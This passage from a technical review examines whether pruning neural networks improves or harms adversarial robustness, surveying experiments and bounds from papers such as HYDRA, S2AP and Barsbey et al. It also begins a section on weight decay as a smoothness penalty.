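Their largest gain, 4.29 points, came from pruning ResNet56's filters with a different scoring method. Pruning made VGG16, the shallowest of the three networks, easier to fool. Jordao and Pedrini suggest that pruning helps deeper networks more because they have more surplus to remove. This fits the overfitting argument, but three networks are a small sample.

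ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM was still low after filter pruning, rising from 21.60% to 25.28%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 0.0% under AutoAttack at this budget, so nearly all the images that the pruned network classified correctly under FGSM probably have adversarial examples that FGSM doesn't find. Pruning may have moved some adversarial examples further from the original images. It may equally have curved the loss surface slightly, so that FGSM's single step misses more often. An iterative attack such as PGD could have distinguished between these explanations, but Jordao and Pedrini did not run one.

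They also tested one network on adversarial pictures computed for another. Accuracy was about 33% when they attacked the pruned ResNet56 with pictures computed for the unpruned one, and they took this as further evidence for pruning. But accuracy was also about 33% when they attacked the unpruned network with pictures computed for the pruned one. The gain therefore seems to come from the attacker using the wrong network and to have little to do with pruning.

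Their results also depended on how they retrained. When they trained the pruned ResNet56 from a new random initialisation instead of fine-tuning it, the FGSM gain was 1.64 points with one training length and 3.64 with another. Training length, which is separate from pruning, therefore changed the result by two points, about half of the largest gain. The tables do not show how much the results varied across repeated runs.

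In another test they deleted filters one at a time, without fine-tuning. For about 8% of the filters, deletion raised FGSM accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. This rose to about 80% of the filters when clean accuracy was allowed to fall by up to one point. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the vulnerability lies in particular surplus filters, since almost any slight damage to the network had the same effect.

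In two other tests, they covered the centre of the picture or altered it with blur, contrast changes and similar effects. VGG16 gained 4.86 points on the covered pictures after filter pruning, although it had lost 2.21 under FGSM. These tests are useful for measuring reliability, but they don't involve a search for the worst case, so they can't show that a network resists an attacker. The comparison with other defences has the same limitation because it used ImageNet pictures with such alterations. Filter pruning gained 1.14 points in that comparison, and the best data-augmentation method gained 7.50. Adversarial training was not included.

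### Stronger attacks and several budgets

Merkle and colleagues aimed to test pruning by the standards researchers apply to defences. They attacked each pruned network directly, with full access to its weights, and used a separate attack for each norm: Brendel and Bethge's for ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner's for ℓ2, and PGD for ℓ∞. They pruned four networks with nine methods at seven levels, including no pruning. They ran each attack with four budgets, chosen so that the smallest had no effect on the unpruned network and the largest fooled it on more than half of the test images.

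The attack budget matters a great deal when testing ordinary networks. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinarily trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 11.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. At 8/255, the standard budget, every ordinary network has accuracy at or near zero, pruned or not, so any difference between them reflects a failure of the attack. A smaller budget can show a real difference, but any gain is then against much weaker attackers than defences usually face.

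Merkle and colleagues concluded that pruning does not necessarily make a network easier to fool, and that there are "sweet spots" where a network is smaller and its robustness is still favourable. They explicitly state that they do not regard pruning as a defence mechanism. Their attacks were much stronger than FGSM, so their results are better evidence than the gains that Jordao and Pedrini found, though for a smaller claim.

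They also measured clean accuracy over a wide range of sparsity, and the results show why researchers should not treat "pruning" as one operation. The figures below are for a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In both columns, the method removed the smallest elements across the whole network over several rounds, with retraining between rounds. The sparsities are derived from the compression rates and are slightly too high for filters, because the filter method left some layers unpruned.

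| Approximate sparsity | Single weights removed | Whole filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.57% | 85.37% |
| 75% | 86.58% | 83.96% |
| 87.5% | 86.82% | 79.55% |
| 93.8% | 86.01% | 66.62% |
| 96.9% | 84.60% | 50.76% |
| 98.4% | 82.36% | 37.92% |

Pruning nearly 94% of the network's individual weights slightly improved its accuracy on clean images, while filter pruning had already lowered accuracy by almost six points at 87.5% sparsity. At the highest level of filter pruning, clean accuracy was only about 38%. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so it would be at most 38% too, whatever the effect of pruning on sensitivity. The best sparsity for pruning individual weights may therefore be one that ruins a network when whole filters are removed.

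Too much sparsity can also harm robustness directly. According to a summary by Barsbey and colleagues, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Lipschitz constant meets condition number* that moderate sparsity can improve robustness, but that excessive sparsity makes the network fragile again by making its weight matrices ill-conditioned, which means they stretch some directions far more than others.

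### How concentration makes a layer steeper

Barsbey and his co-authors turned this imbalance into a bound. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each of which it stretches by a fixed factor called a singular value. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. The square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm. For a layer with an *h* × *h* weight matrix *W*, the bound is

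$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

where the left side is the spectral norm and *k* is a number of singular values that one chooses to keep. The quantity ε is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside the *k* largest, so a small ε means that an engineer could discard the rest at little cost. The quantity β measures how uneven the *k* largest are: the smallest of them equals (1 − β) times the largest. In the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1), the top two values make up the same share of the total, but β is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

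The proof uses the *k* largest singular values, which add up to (1 − ε) times the total of all the singular values. Each of the *k* is at least (1 − β) times the spectral norm, so *k*(1 − β)‖*W*‖₂ is at most (1 − ε) times the total. The total is at most √*h* times the Frobenius norm.

Two diagonal 4×4 matrices illustrate the bound. The first is the copying layer from earlier, with (1, 1, 1, 1) on its diagonal, a Frobenius norm of 2 and a spectral norm of 1. The second has (2, 0, 0, 0) on its diagonal, and its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 2. With *k* = 1, β is zero. In the first matrix, three quarters of the total lies outside the largest singular value, so the bound is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1, which is exact. In the second, none of the total lies outside the largest singular value, so the bound is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, twice the true value.

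An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change the first layer's output by 0.5 in any direction. The change can be 1.0 in the second layer, but only if the attacker pushes along the one direction that the layer still passes on. The second layer is easier to compress, because an engineer can delete three of its four rows without changing what it computes.

A rising upper limit doesn't prove that the norm beneath it rises, so Barsbey and his co-authors also derived a lower limit:

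$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \;\le\; \|W\|_2$$

If only *k* singular values are above zero, their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the largest is at least ‖*W*‖_F/√*k*. This bound is exactly 1 for the first matrix (*k* = 4) and exactly 2 for the second (*k* = 1). For a single layer with a fixed Frobenius norm, concentrating the weights in very few directions therefore forces the spectral norm up.

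Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's layers usually gives far too high an estimate, because it assumes that the most sensitive directions of successive layers line up perfectly. If the first layer's amplified output points in a direction to which the second layer is insensitive, the attack has no further effect. The full bound for a network therefore includes a correction for how well neighbouring layers align. Barsbey and his co-authors compared this bound with the actual rise in loss under attack, on small networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bound was about ten times too high, but its correlation with the measured rise was 0.947, which is good enough to rank networks by vulnerability, though not to certify any of them.

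The same theorem has a version for ℓ∞ attacks, where the two kinds of sparsity have opposite effects on the relevant norm, the largest row sum of absolute weights. This norm rises if a few rows dominate the matrix, which makes neurons easy to prune, and falls if a few weights dominate within each row. For example, the rows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both contribute 4 to the squared Frobenius norm, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change the first neuron's input by four times the budget and the second's by only twice the budget. When Barsbey and his co-authors added a penalty that pushes single weights towards zero, it offset the harm from dominant rows under ℓ∞ attacks. It gave no such benefit against ℓ2 attacks on networks whose singular values were concentrated. This may partly explain why experiments with unstructured pruning, such as those of Guo and colleagues, have tended to give better results.

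### Networks trained to be compressible

To test the theory, Barsbey and colleagues mostly attacked unpruned networks that they had trained with a penalty that makes pruning easy. This separates the effect of concentration from the effect of pruning. Their usual attack was AutoPGD, the form of PGD included in AutoAttack, at a quarter of the standard budget for ordinarily trained networks.

The first test used a network with one hidden layer on MNIST. Training held that layer's Frobenius norm constant and penalised the sum of its singular values, so it could only redistribute the weights. As the penalty grew, the network tolerated more pruning of its weakest singular directions, and its accuracy under attack fell sharply. Another test compared the directions of 100 attacks on a similar pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one compressible. Attacks on the ordinary network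 used all of the 20 strongest directions, while those on the compressible network concentrated on a few. An attack with access only to the network's outputs found the same directions, but took about 200 steps, compared with about six for PGD.

The pattern held for fully connected networks and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and for two other convolutional networks on other datasets. For ResNet18, it also held under FGSM, Square and the full AutoAttack suite. Since Square does not use gradients, gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

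They reported exact figures for two transformers that others had trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, adding a penalty on the norm of each row of weights, which drives the weights of whole neurons towards zero.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
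| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are more informative because clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, while accuracy under attack fell by 30.1. Worse performance on the task therefore does not explain the network's vulnerability. Anyone who checked only clean accuracy would have thought the network was fine and ready for pruning.

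Dominant directions also help an attacker make a single change that works on many pictures, called a universal adversarial example. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made networks easier to fool one picture at a time but did not produce universal examples, while concentrating the weights did both. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. When Barsbey and his co-authors trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10, the more compressible networks were again easier to fool.

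One of their side results may explain the sweet spots. The usual row-length penalty shrinks the weights overall and also concentrates them in a few rows. With ResNet18, a very weak penalty improved robustness a little, and a stronger one reduced it. Barsbey and his co-authors' explanation is that smaller weights make the network less sensitive but concentration makes it more sensitive, and the second effect eventually outweighs the first. Mild pruning of an ordinary network could have a small benefit for the same reason.

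### A proof that pruning cannot weaken a guarantee

The title of another 2025 paper, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues), seems to contradict all this. The paper studied reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses actions and is trained to increase the reward they earn. The attacker alters what the policy observes at each moment, within a budget ε, but the environment still evolves from its true state. The value of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from that state onward, with later rewards counting for less. The robustness gap is the amount by which the attacker can reduce this value.

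Their theorem puts an upper limit on this gap:

$$\max_s\big\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\, c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon$$

Here *V* is the value without an attack and Ṽ the value under the best possible attack. The constant α depends on the largest possible reward and on how much later rewards count, and *c* depends on how much randomness the policy adds to its actions. Only *L̃* depends on the weights. It is an upper estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, and Pedley and his co-authors get it by multiplying together one number per layer, the smaller of

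$$\|W\|_F \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\|W\|_1\,\|W\|_\infty}$$

where ‖*W*‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights and ‖*W*‖∞ the largest row sum. Both numbers are at least as large as the spectral norm. Neither can go up when a weight becomes zero, because both depend only on the absolute sizes of the weights. So *L̃* can't go up under pruning, and neither can the limit on the robustness gap.

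The proof assumes that pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, that the activation functions have a limited slope, and that the actions either have a fixed amount of random noise or are chosen from a finite set. The argument about norms does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would also apply to image classifiers.

The theorem is only about the guarantee, though, which can improve while the network gets steeper. In the earlier 2×2 example, deleting one weight raised the spectral norm from 1.41 to 1.62 but lowers the estimate of Pedley and his co-authors from 2 to 1.73. The guarantee is still correct, because 1.62 is less than 1.73, but the layer is now easier to exploit. Pedley and his co-authors acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that a tighter estimate they derive from the Jacobian at each state does not always fall when weights are pruned.

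The guarantee is also too loose to be of practical use with their own settings. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and gave the actions noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. That makes α*c* about 79,000 times the largest reward per step. Two values can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, however good the attack. At their budget of 0.075 for one of the tasks, the theorem therefore says something new only if *L̃* is below about 0.034, which would mean a policy that hardly reacts to what it observes. (This takes the budget as an ℓ2 limit, as the proof does. The experiments used ℓ∞, which allows larger changes and makes the requirement stricter still.)

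A policy with every weight set to zero would satisfy the theorem perfectly, because its actions don't depend on its observations and an attacker can't change them by altering what it observes. Pedley and his co-authors address this with a second result that adds a term for the performance lost to pruning. The term grows with the total size of the deleted weights, which is one reason to delete the smallest.

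### What happened on the three control tasks

Pedley and his co-authors tested policies with two hidden layers on three simulated robots, hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d. They increased sparsity gradually during training and attacked the policies in four ways, from random noise to attacks that follow the policy's gradients. The baseline was an unpruned policy trained with a penalty on how much its actions can change within the budget, so it was already more robust than an ordinary one. Pruning also helped on hopper when they trained without that penalty.

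The table compares magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, with random deletion. The sparsity for each method was chosen to give the best average of clean and attacked reward. A reward of 1.00 equals the unpruned baseline, and the last column averages over attacks.

| Task and method | Best sparsity | Clean reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
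| hopper, random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| walker2d, magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| walker2d, random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| halfcheetah, magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| halfcheetah, random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

These gains are larger than any Jordao and Pedrini found for images, but there are reasons for caution. The best sparsity was chosen from many after the results were known. Pedley and colleagues report that robustness on walker2d collapses beyond 50% sparsity, yet in their table magnitude pruning does best at 70%. They call random pruning the least reliable method, yet it had the highest average reward under attack in all three tasks. On walker2d, magnitude pruning raised clean reward more than attacked reward, so it may have made the policy better at walking rather than more robust.

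The results also varied widely between training runs. With magnitude pruning, the worst of five runs on walker2d earned 0.53 of the baseline's reward under attack, and the worst run of a variant of the method earned 0.22. That is a severe failure, even if the baseline is an average, which a worst run would usually look poor beside. Even at its best sparsity, the variant averaged 0.90 of the baseline's reward on walker2d, both clean and under attack. Pruning clearly can hurt robustness in the sense of how well a policy does under attack.

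### Fixed weights and retrained weights

The two theories contradict each other less than their titles and abstracts do. Pedley et al. keep the surviving weights fixed and let the norm fall, while Barsbey et al. keep the norm fixed and let the weights concentrate. Deleting three entries from the matrix with (1, 1, 1, 1) on its diagonal gives (1, 0, 0, 0), whose spectral norm is still 1. Reaching (2, 0, 0, 0) also requires doubling the remaining weight.

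Fine-tuning can enlarge the weights that remain after pruning. The pruned layer passes on only a quarter of the directions it used to, so the network has lost the evidence that the other three quarters carried. Training on clean pictures rewards it for restoring the lead of the right class, and larger weights are one way to do so. Pedley and his co-authors note that training between rounds of pruning can increase the weights again, so their theorem doesn't imply that robustness improves steadily. There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning harms robustness. Barsbey and his co-authors pruned a ResNet18 and fine-tuned it, and its robustness then deteriorated much faster than its clean accuracy. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned on adversarial examples, so the cause was probably not just that clean fine-tuning undid the network's earlier adversarial training.

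Even with fixed weights, the effect of pruning on the spectral norm depends on what one deletes. Removing a whole row from a matrix never raises the norm, because it only removes one entry from each output vector, which can't make the vector longer. Removing a whole column can't raise it either. Removing a neuron deletes a row from one layer's matrix and a column from the next, so structured pruning without retraining never raises the spectral norm of any individual layer. Zeroing single weights can raise it, as the 2×2 matrix shows.

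It would be natural to conclude that removing neurons can't make the whole network steeper, but that is false. Suppose two neurons both compute the positive part of the same input *x*, and the output is 3 times the first minus 2 times the second. For positive *x* the slope is 1. If an engineer deletes the second neuron, the slope becomes 3, because the two had been partly cancelling each other. The product of the layers' spectral norms meanwhile falls from about 5.1 to 3. A guarantee based on that product gets better while the network becomes three times as sensitive. (The universal law adds a separate worry, that a network with fewer weights has to be steeper if it fits its noisy training data equally closely.)

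In theory, structured pruning looks safer than unstructured pruning when the weights stay fixed, but it looks more dangerous in the experiments with retraining. This is probably because removing whole filters does more damage, as the clean accuracies on Imagenette suggest, and leaves fewer places to repair it. Unstructured pruning spreads the damage more thinly, and sparse rows may even help against ℓ∞ attacks.

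Grouped kernel pruning, a method between the two, offers a partial test of this explanation. It removes kernels, the slices of a filter that each read one input channel, instead of whole filters. *One Less Reason for Filter Pruning* (Zhong et al., 2023) presented it as a way to gain adversarial robustness without adversarial training. Barsbey and his co-authors ran the published code on a ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and compared it with standard filter pruning. Grouped kernel pruning produced networks with smaller ℓ∞ operator norms (the largest row sums), although it isn't designed to reduce them. This fits the view that the way pruning distributes the remaining weights matters more than how many it removes. However, the comparison covered only one architecture and one dataset, and it did not test whether the smaller norms caused the robustness.

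## Pruning networks trained against attacks

An adversarially trained network already withstands strong attacks, so pruning could reduce its robustness as well as improve it. Robust networks also tend to be large, which gives engineers a reason to prune them even if robustness doesn't improve. It therefore matters whether pruning can make such a network more robust or will, at best, make it only slightly less so.

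Early methods trained a network adversarially, deleted its smallest weights and fine-tuned the rest on adversarial examples. In *HYDRA* (2020), Sehwag, Wang and colleagues objected that deleting the smallest weights, a rule developed for ordinary training, performs poorly on robust networks.

### How HYDRA chooses weights

HYDRA lets the adversarial loss decide which weights to delete:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
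2. Give every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
3. Hold the weights fixed and train the scores. At each step, the network uses only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, computes its loss on adversarial pictures, and adjusts all the scores to reduce that loss.
4. Keep the top-scoring weights in each layer, for example 10% of them, and set the rest to zero.
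5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

The third step has a technical problem. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The method therefore computes the gradient as if the mask had a slope of 1. Each step then changes the size of a score by

$$\Delta |s_i| = -\eta\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_i m_i)}$$

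where η is the step size, θᵢ the weight and mᵢ its entry in the mask. For a deleted weight, θᵢ times the derivative is roughly how much the adversarial loss would change if the weight came back. Its score therefore grows if restoring it would help, and a deleted weight can return.

A weight's effect depends on both its size and the value it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on a value that is nearly always zero does less than a weight of 0.1 on a value that is often 1. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA deleted some large weights and kept smaller ones, though it still deleted the very smallest, as the older rule would. Weight size was still a useful starting point for HYDRA's scores. With random initial scores, a VGG16 pruned to 90% sparsity had about 45% robust accuracy, compared with 47.7% for deleting the smallest weights.

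The table gives the accuracy of a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. The full network scored 82.7% on clean images and 51.9% under attack.

| Sparsity | Sparse network trained from scratch | Smallest weights deleted | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% / 45.6% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
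| 99% | 34.4% / 24.6% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

These results were very good for 2020. At 99% sparsity, only about 153,000 of the 15.3 million weights remain, yet the network keeps four fifths of its robust accuracy. A network that was equally sparse from the start did far worse, so the extra weights were useful during training even though most could be removed afterwards.

Robustness needs more weights than clean accuracy does. Sehwag and colleagues trained small networks from scratch at 75% sparsity and compared each with a dense network trained the same way. The sparse network reached 92% of the dense one's clean accuracy with ordinary training, but only 74% of its robust accuracy with adversarial training. This fits the universal law of robustness, which implies that fitting data smoothly takes more parameters than just fitting it. Deleting whole filters did much more harm than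 deleting individual weights. With half its filters removed, HYDRA's VGG16 had 38.0% robust accuracy and only 52.9% clean accuracy.

### Robust networks inside vulnerable ones

In one of their experiments, deleting weights did create robustness. An ordinarily trained VGG16 had 0% accuracy under PGD attack. Using the HYDRA search to delete half of its weights, with no fine-tuning, raised this to 43.5%.

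The search even works on untrained weights. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet18 with random weights reached about 34% accuracy under AutoAttack after a similar search had deleted 80 to 95% of them. A weak attack therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The search is effectively adversarial training that adjusts a mask instead of the weights. It used adversarial pictures throughout, and choosing which of 15 million weights to keep allows an enormous range of networks. Its results therefore don't show that the deleted weights had been causing the vulnerability. When Sehwag and his co-authors started the same search from an adversarially trained VGG16, the half-sized network had 51.4% robust accuracy, slightly less than the full network's 51.9%.

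### Which pictures a pruned network loses

Most of these results came from tests with PGD. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023), in *Samples on Thin Ice*, ran AutoAttack on twelve CIFAR-10 networks that HYDRA and two older methods, ATMC and ADMM, had pruned to 90% or 95% sparsity. Eleven were less robust than previously reported. The difference was 2.4 to 3.6 points for HYDRA, up to 5.8 for ADMM, and about 5 to 7 for ATMC.

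The test used 1,000 images, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. One ADMM network scored 0.7 points higher under AutoAttack than its earlier figure, probably by chance. The overestimation isn't specific to pruned networks. When Sehwag and his co-authors ran AutoAttack on two of their own networks, the full VGG16 fell from 51.9% under PGD to 48.3%, and the version at 95% sparsity fell from 48.7% to 44.8%. Pruning lowered the score by 3.2 points under PGD and 3.5 under AutoAttack, so there is little sign that it masked gradients.

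*Samples on Thin Ice* also examined which pictures change class after pruning. Piras and colleagues estimated a picture's distance from the dense network's decision boundary using an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the network's answer. They then compared the dense and pruned networks on all 10,000 unmodified test pictures. After pruning, 3 to 6% of the answers went from right to wrong and 1 to 5% went from wrong to right. Depending on the network, a random picture whose answer became wrong had a probability of 0.89 to 0.96 of being closer to the dense network's boundary than a random picture whose answer stayed right.

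This makes sense if pruning and fine-tuning shift the boundary by a small amount almost everywhere, because a picture changes class only if the shift is larger than its distance from the boundary. For a wide ResNet that HYDRA had pruned to 90%, the probability was 0.955. An attacker could already fool the dense version of this network on about a third of the pictures it classified correctly, so most of the lost pictures were probably vulnerable before pruning. By the same reasoning, pruning should reduce robust accuracy mainly on pictures whose distance from the boundary was only just over the attack budget. Piras and his co-authors suggest weighting training pictures by this distance, but did not try it.

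### A common test for pruning methods

By 2024 there were many more methods. Piras and colleagues, in their survey *Adversarial Pruning*, found 26 and classified them by when and how they prune. Fifteen prune after training, six before the main training run, and five during it. They also differ in whether they remove single weights or filters, whether they remove the same share of every layer, and how they rank what to remove. Researchers had tested the methods in too many different ways to compare the results, and little more than a third of the original papers had used AutoAttack.

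The benchmark tested a ResNet18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, pruned with every method whose code could be made to work. It removed 90%, 95% and 99% of individual weights, or 50%, 75% and 90% of filters, and ran AutoAttack on the entire test set with perturbations of up to 8/255. HYDRA's scores are lower than those reported in 2020 because the benchmark trained it without the 500,000 extra images it originally used.

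The table shows robust accuracy for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with single weights removed.

| Method | Dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
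| Smallest weights, equal share per layer | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Smallest weights, LAMP shares | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

Like HYDRA, HARP learns scores, but it also learns how much to remove from each layer. FlyingBird deletes and restores weights during training, so it does not start from a separate dense network. It also adjusts the sparsity of each layer. These were the only two methods to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity.

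How many weights each layer loses seems to matter about as much as how the weights are scored. The methods in the last two rows both delete the smallest weights, but LAMP uses a simple formula to decide how many to delete from each layer. At 99% sparsity, this raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points over the plain rule. HYDRA, which removes the same share from every layer and trains its scores on adversarial images, raised it by 8.8 points. LAMP's formula therefore achieved nearly four fifths of HYDRA's gain with almost no computation.

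At 90% sparsity, HARP's clean accuracy rose from 81.30% to 83.38%, while its robust accuracy fell by 4.08 points. The ranking of HYDRA, HARP and FlyingBird depends on the attack budget. HARP was the most robust to small changes and HYDRA to large ones, while FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255.

### Making the choice of weights more stable

*S2AP*, from October 2025, tries to improve methods that train importance scores. Only the ranking of the scores determines which weights survive, so a tiny change near the cutoff can replace one weight with another. If the lowest-scoring weight kept has a score of 0.501 and the highest-scoring weight removed has 0.499, a change of 0.003 in either score is enough to swap them. The adversarial loss is sharp in the space of scores if small changes like this raise it a lot.

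Piras and colleagues therefore train the scores against their own worst small change:

$$\min_s\ \max_{\|z_l\|\,\le\,\gamma\|s_l\|}\ \hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\big)$$

Here *M* is the mask that keeps the top *k* scores, *L̂* is the loss on adversarial pictures, and *z* is a change to the scores. The size of *z* in each layer *l* is limited to a small fraction γ of the size of that layer's scores, and γ was between 0.001 and 0.0075 in the tests on convolutional networks. Each training step finds a *z* that raises the loss, adds it to the scores, computes the gradient, updates the scores, and then subtracts *z*. This resembles adversarial training, but the attack changes the scores instead of the pixels. Fine-tuning then applies the same idea to the remaining weights.

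Piras and his co-authors added this to HARP and HYDRA and tested three CIFAR-10 networks at four sparsities. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, with an average gain of about 0.7. Many of these gains are no larger than the reported standard deviations. Results on SVHN were erratic. The same wide ResNet pruned with HYDRA lost 5.1 points at 95% sparsity and gained 11.2 at 99%. Gains on ImageNet were more consistent, from about 1 to 4 points. The pruning stage took 6% to 23% longer, according to the reported running times.

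The effect on the mask itself was sometimes much larger. For a VGG16 pruned to 99% sparsity with HARP, S2AP raised robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.22% to 36.41%. After fine-tuning, the difference was only 0.66 points. Fine-tuning can apparently repair most of the damage from a poor choice of weights, which limits how much a better choice can help.

### Random deletion by faulty hardware

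By contrast, Dangarikar and Merkel (August 2026) removed weights at random rather than selecting them with a pruning method. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, they simulated chips in which some weights become stuck at zero, which has the same effect on the network as random pruning without fine-tuning.

One study adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, deleted its smallest weights, retrained it and attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Over five runs, accuracy under PGD averaged 91.2% without pruning, 91 to 92% at intermediate sparsity levels and 89.6% at 80% sparsity. Faults in 40% of the unpruned network's weights cut its accuracy under PGD to 60.5%, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Pruning the smallest weights and then retraining could thus remove twice as many weights with far less damage, though the study doesn't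 separate the effect of selecting the weights from that of retraining.

Dangarikar and Merkel also found that adversarially trained networks lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones. Their runs varied too much to show whether pruned networks were more sensitive to faults. They tested on MNIST, which is an easy test, and did not use AutoAttack.

### Pruned networks compared with dense ones

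Pruning does not appear to be a defence in its own right. The benchmark of Piras and colleagues allows 48 comparisons on CIFAR-10 between a pruned network and the dense network it came from, 30 with single weights removed and 18 with filters removed. The pruned network was more robust in only one, a VGG16 that HYDRA had pruned to 90%, and the gain was 1.03 points.

On SVHN, pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than dense ones in 9 of 35 comparisons, by up to 4.7 points. But six of those nine comparisons were with the same dense ResNet18, whose robust accuracy of 42.08% was lower than that of most other dense networks on SVHN. Piras and his co-authors had trouble training several methods on SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

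Other experiments have produced small gains over dense networks. With S2AP and HARP, a wide ResNet at 90% sparsity had 51.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.12% for its dense original. But the pruned network had 20 epochs of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning that the dense network did not, and the fine-tuning used a technique known to improve robustness by itself. On ImageNet, every pruned network in the *S2AP* tests was less robust than the dense one.

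*HYDRA* reports a gain in guaranteed accuracy, which no attack can overturn. For a network trained to give guarantees at 2/255, this accuracy rose from 45.5% to 46.1% after pruning. It was 46.1% at both 10% and 90% sparsity, so the additional training probably contributed more than removing weights did.

The benchmark results support pruning much more strongly as compression than as a defence. With 99% of its weights removed, a ResNet18 pruned with HARP kept 92% of its robust accuracy. This mostly saves storage, since ordinary hardware gains little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Pruning lowered robust accuracy in 47 of the 48 comparisons on CIFAR-10, and the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

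## Weight decay: penalising the Frobenius norm of the weights

Weight decay is the simplest smoothness penalty, and most engineers already use a little of it. It keeps the network at its full size and adds the squared Frobenius norm of every layer's weight matrix to the training loss:

$$\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\ y_i\big)\ +\ \lambda \sum_{l} \|W_l\|_F^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the added term is 2λ*W*, so each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate, in addition to the usual gradient update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is 0.9999, so a weight that does not affect the rest of the loss shrinks to about 37% of its size in 10,000 steps.

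### From small weights to a small Lipschitz constant

A ReLU network alternates weight matrices with a function that replaces negative values with zero. That function never moves two inputs further apart, and a matrix multiplies their distance by at most its spectral norm. For a network with *k* layers, this gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \le\ \prod_{l=1}^{k}\|W_l\|_2\ \le\ \prod_{l=1}^{k}\|W_l\|_F\ \le\ \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\|W_l\|_F^2\Big)^{k/2}$$

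The last step holds because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Weight decay penalises the sum on the right, and shrinking that sum lowers an upper bound on how steep the network can be.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues calculated layer-by-layer bounds of this kind for an ImageNet network and suggested penalising them. They noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but that large bounds don't show that any exist.

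The bounds loosen quickly as the network gets deeper. The two ten-layer networks below output the positive part of each input, so each has a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Ten layers | True constant | Product of spectral norms | Product of Frobenius norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 copying layers | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 2×2 diagonal layers, (2, ½) and (½, 2) in turn | 1 | 1,024 | about 1,387 |

Each copying layer again has a Frobenius norm of 2. In the second network, each layer undoes the previous layer's stretching, but the product of spectral norms does not reflect this cancellation.

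Real layers are much wider. For ten copying layers with 512 neurons each, the Frobenius product is about 35 trillion. Dividing every weight by about 22.6 would bring it down to 1, but would also shrink the network's scores 35-trillion-fold. Weight decay therefore can't give a useful guarantee for a wide, deep network, and the case for it depends on experiments.

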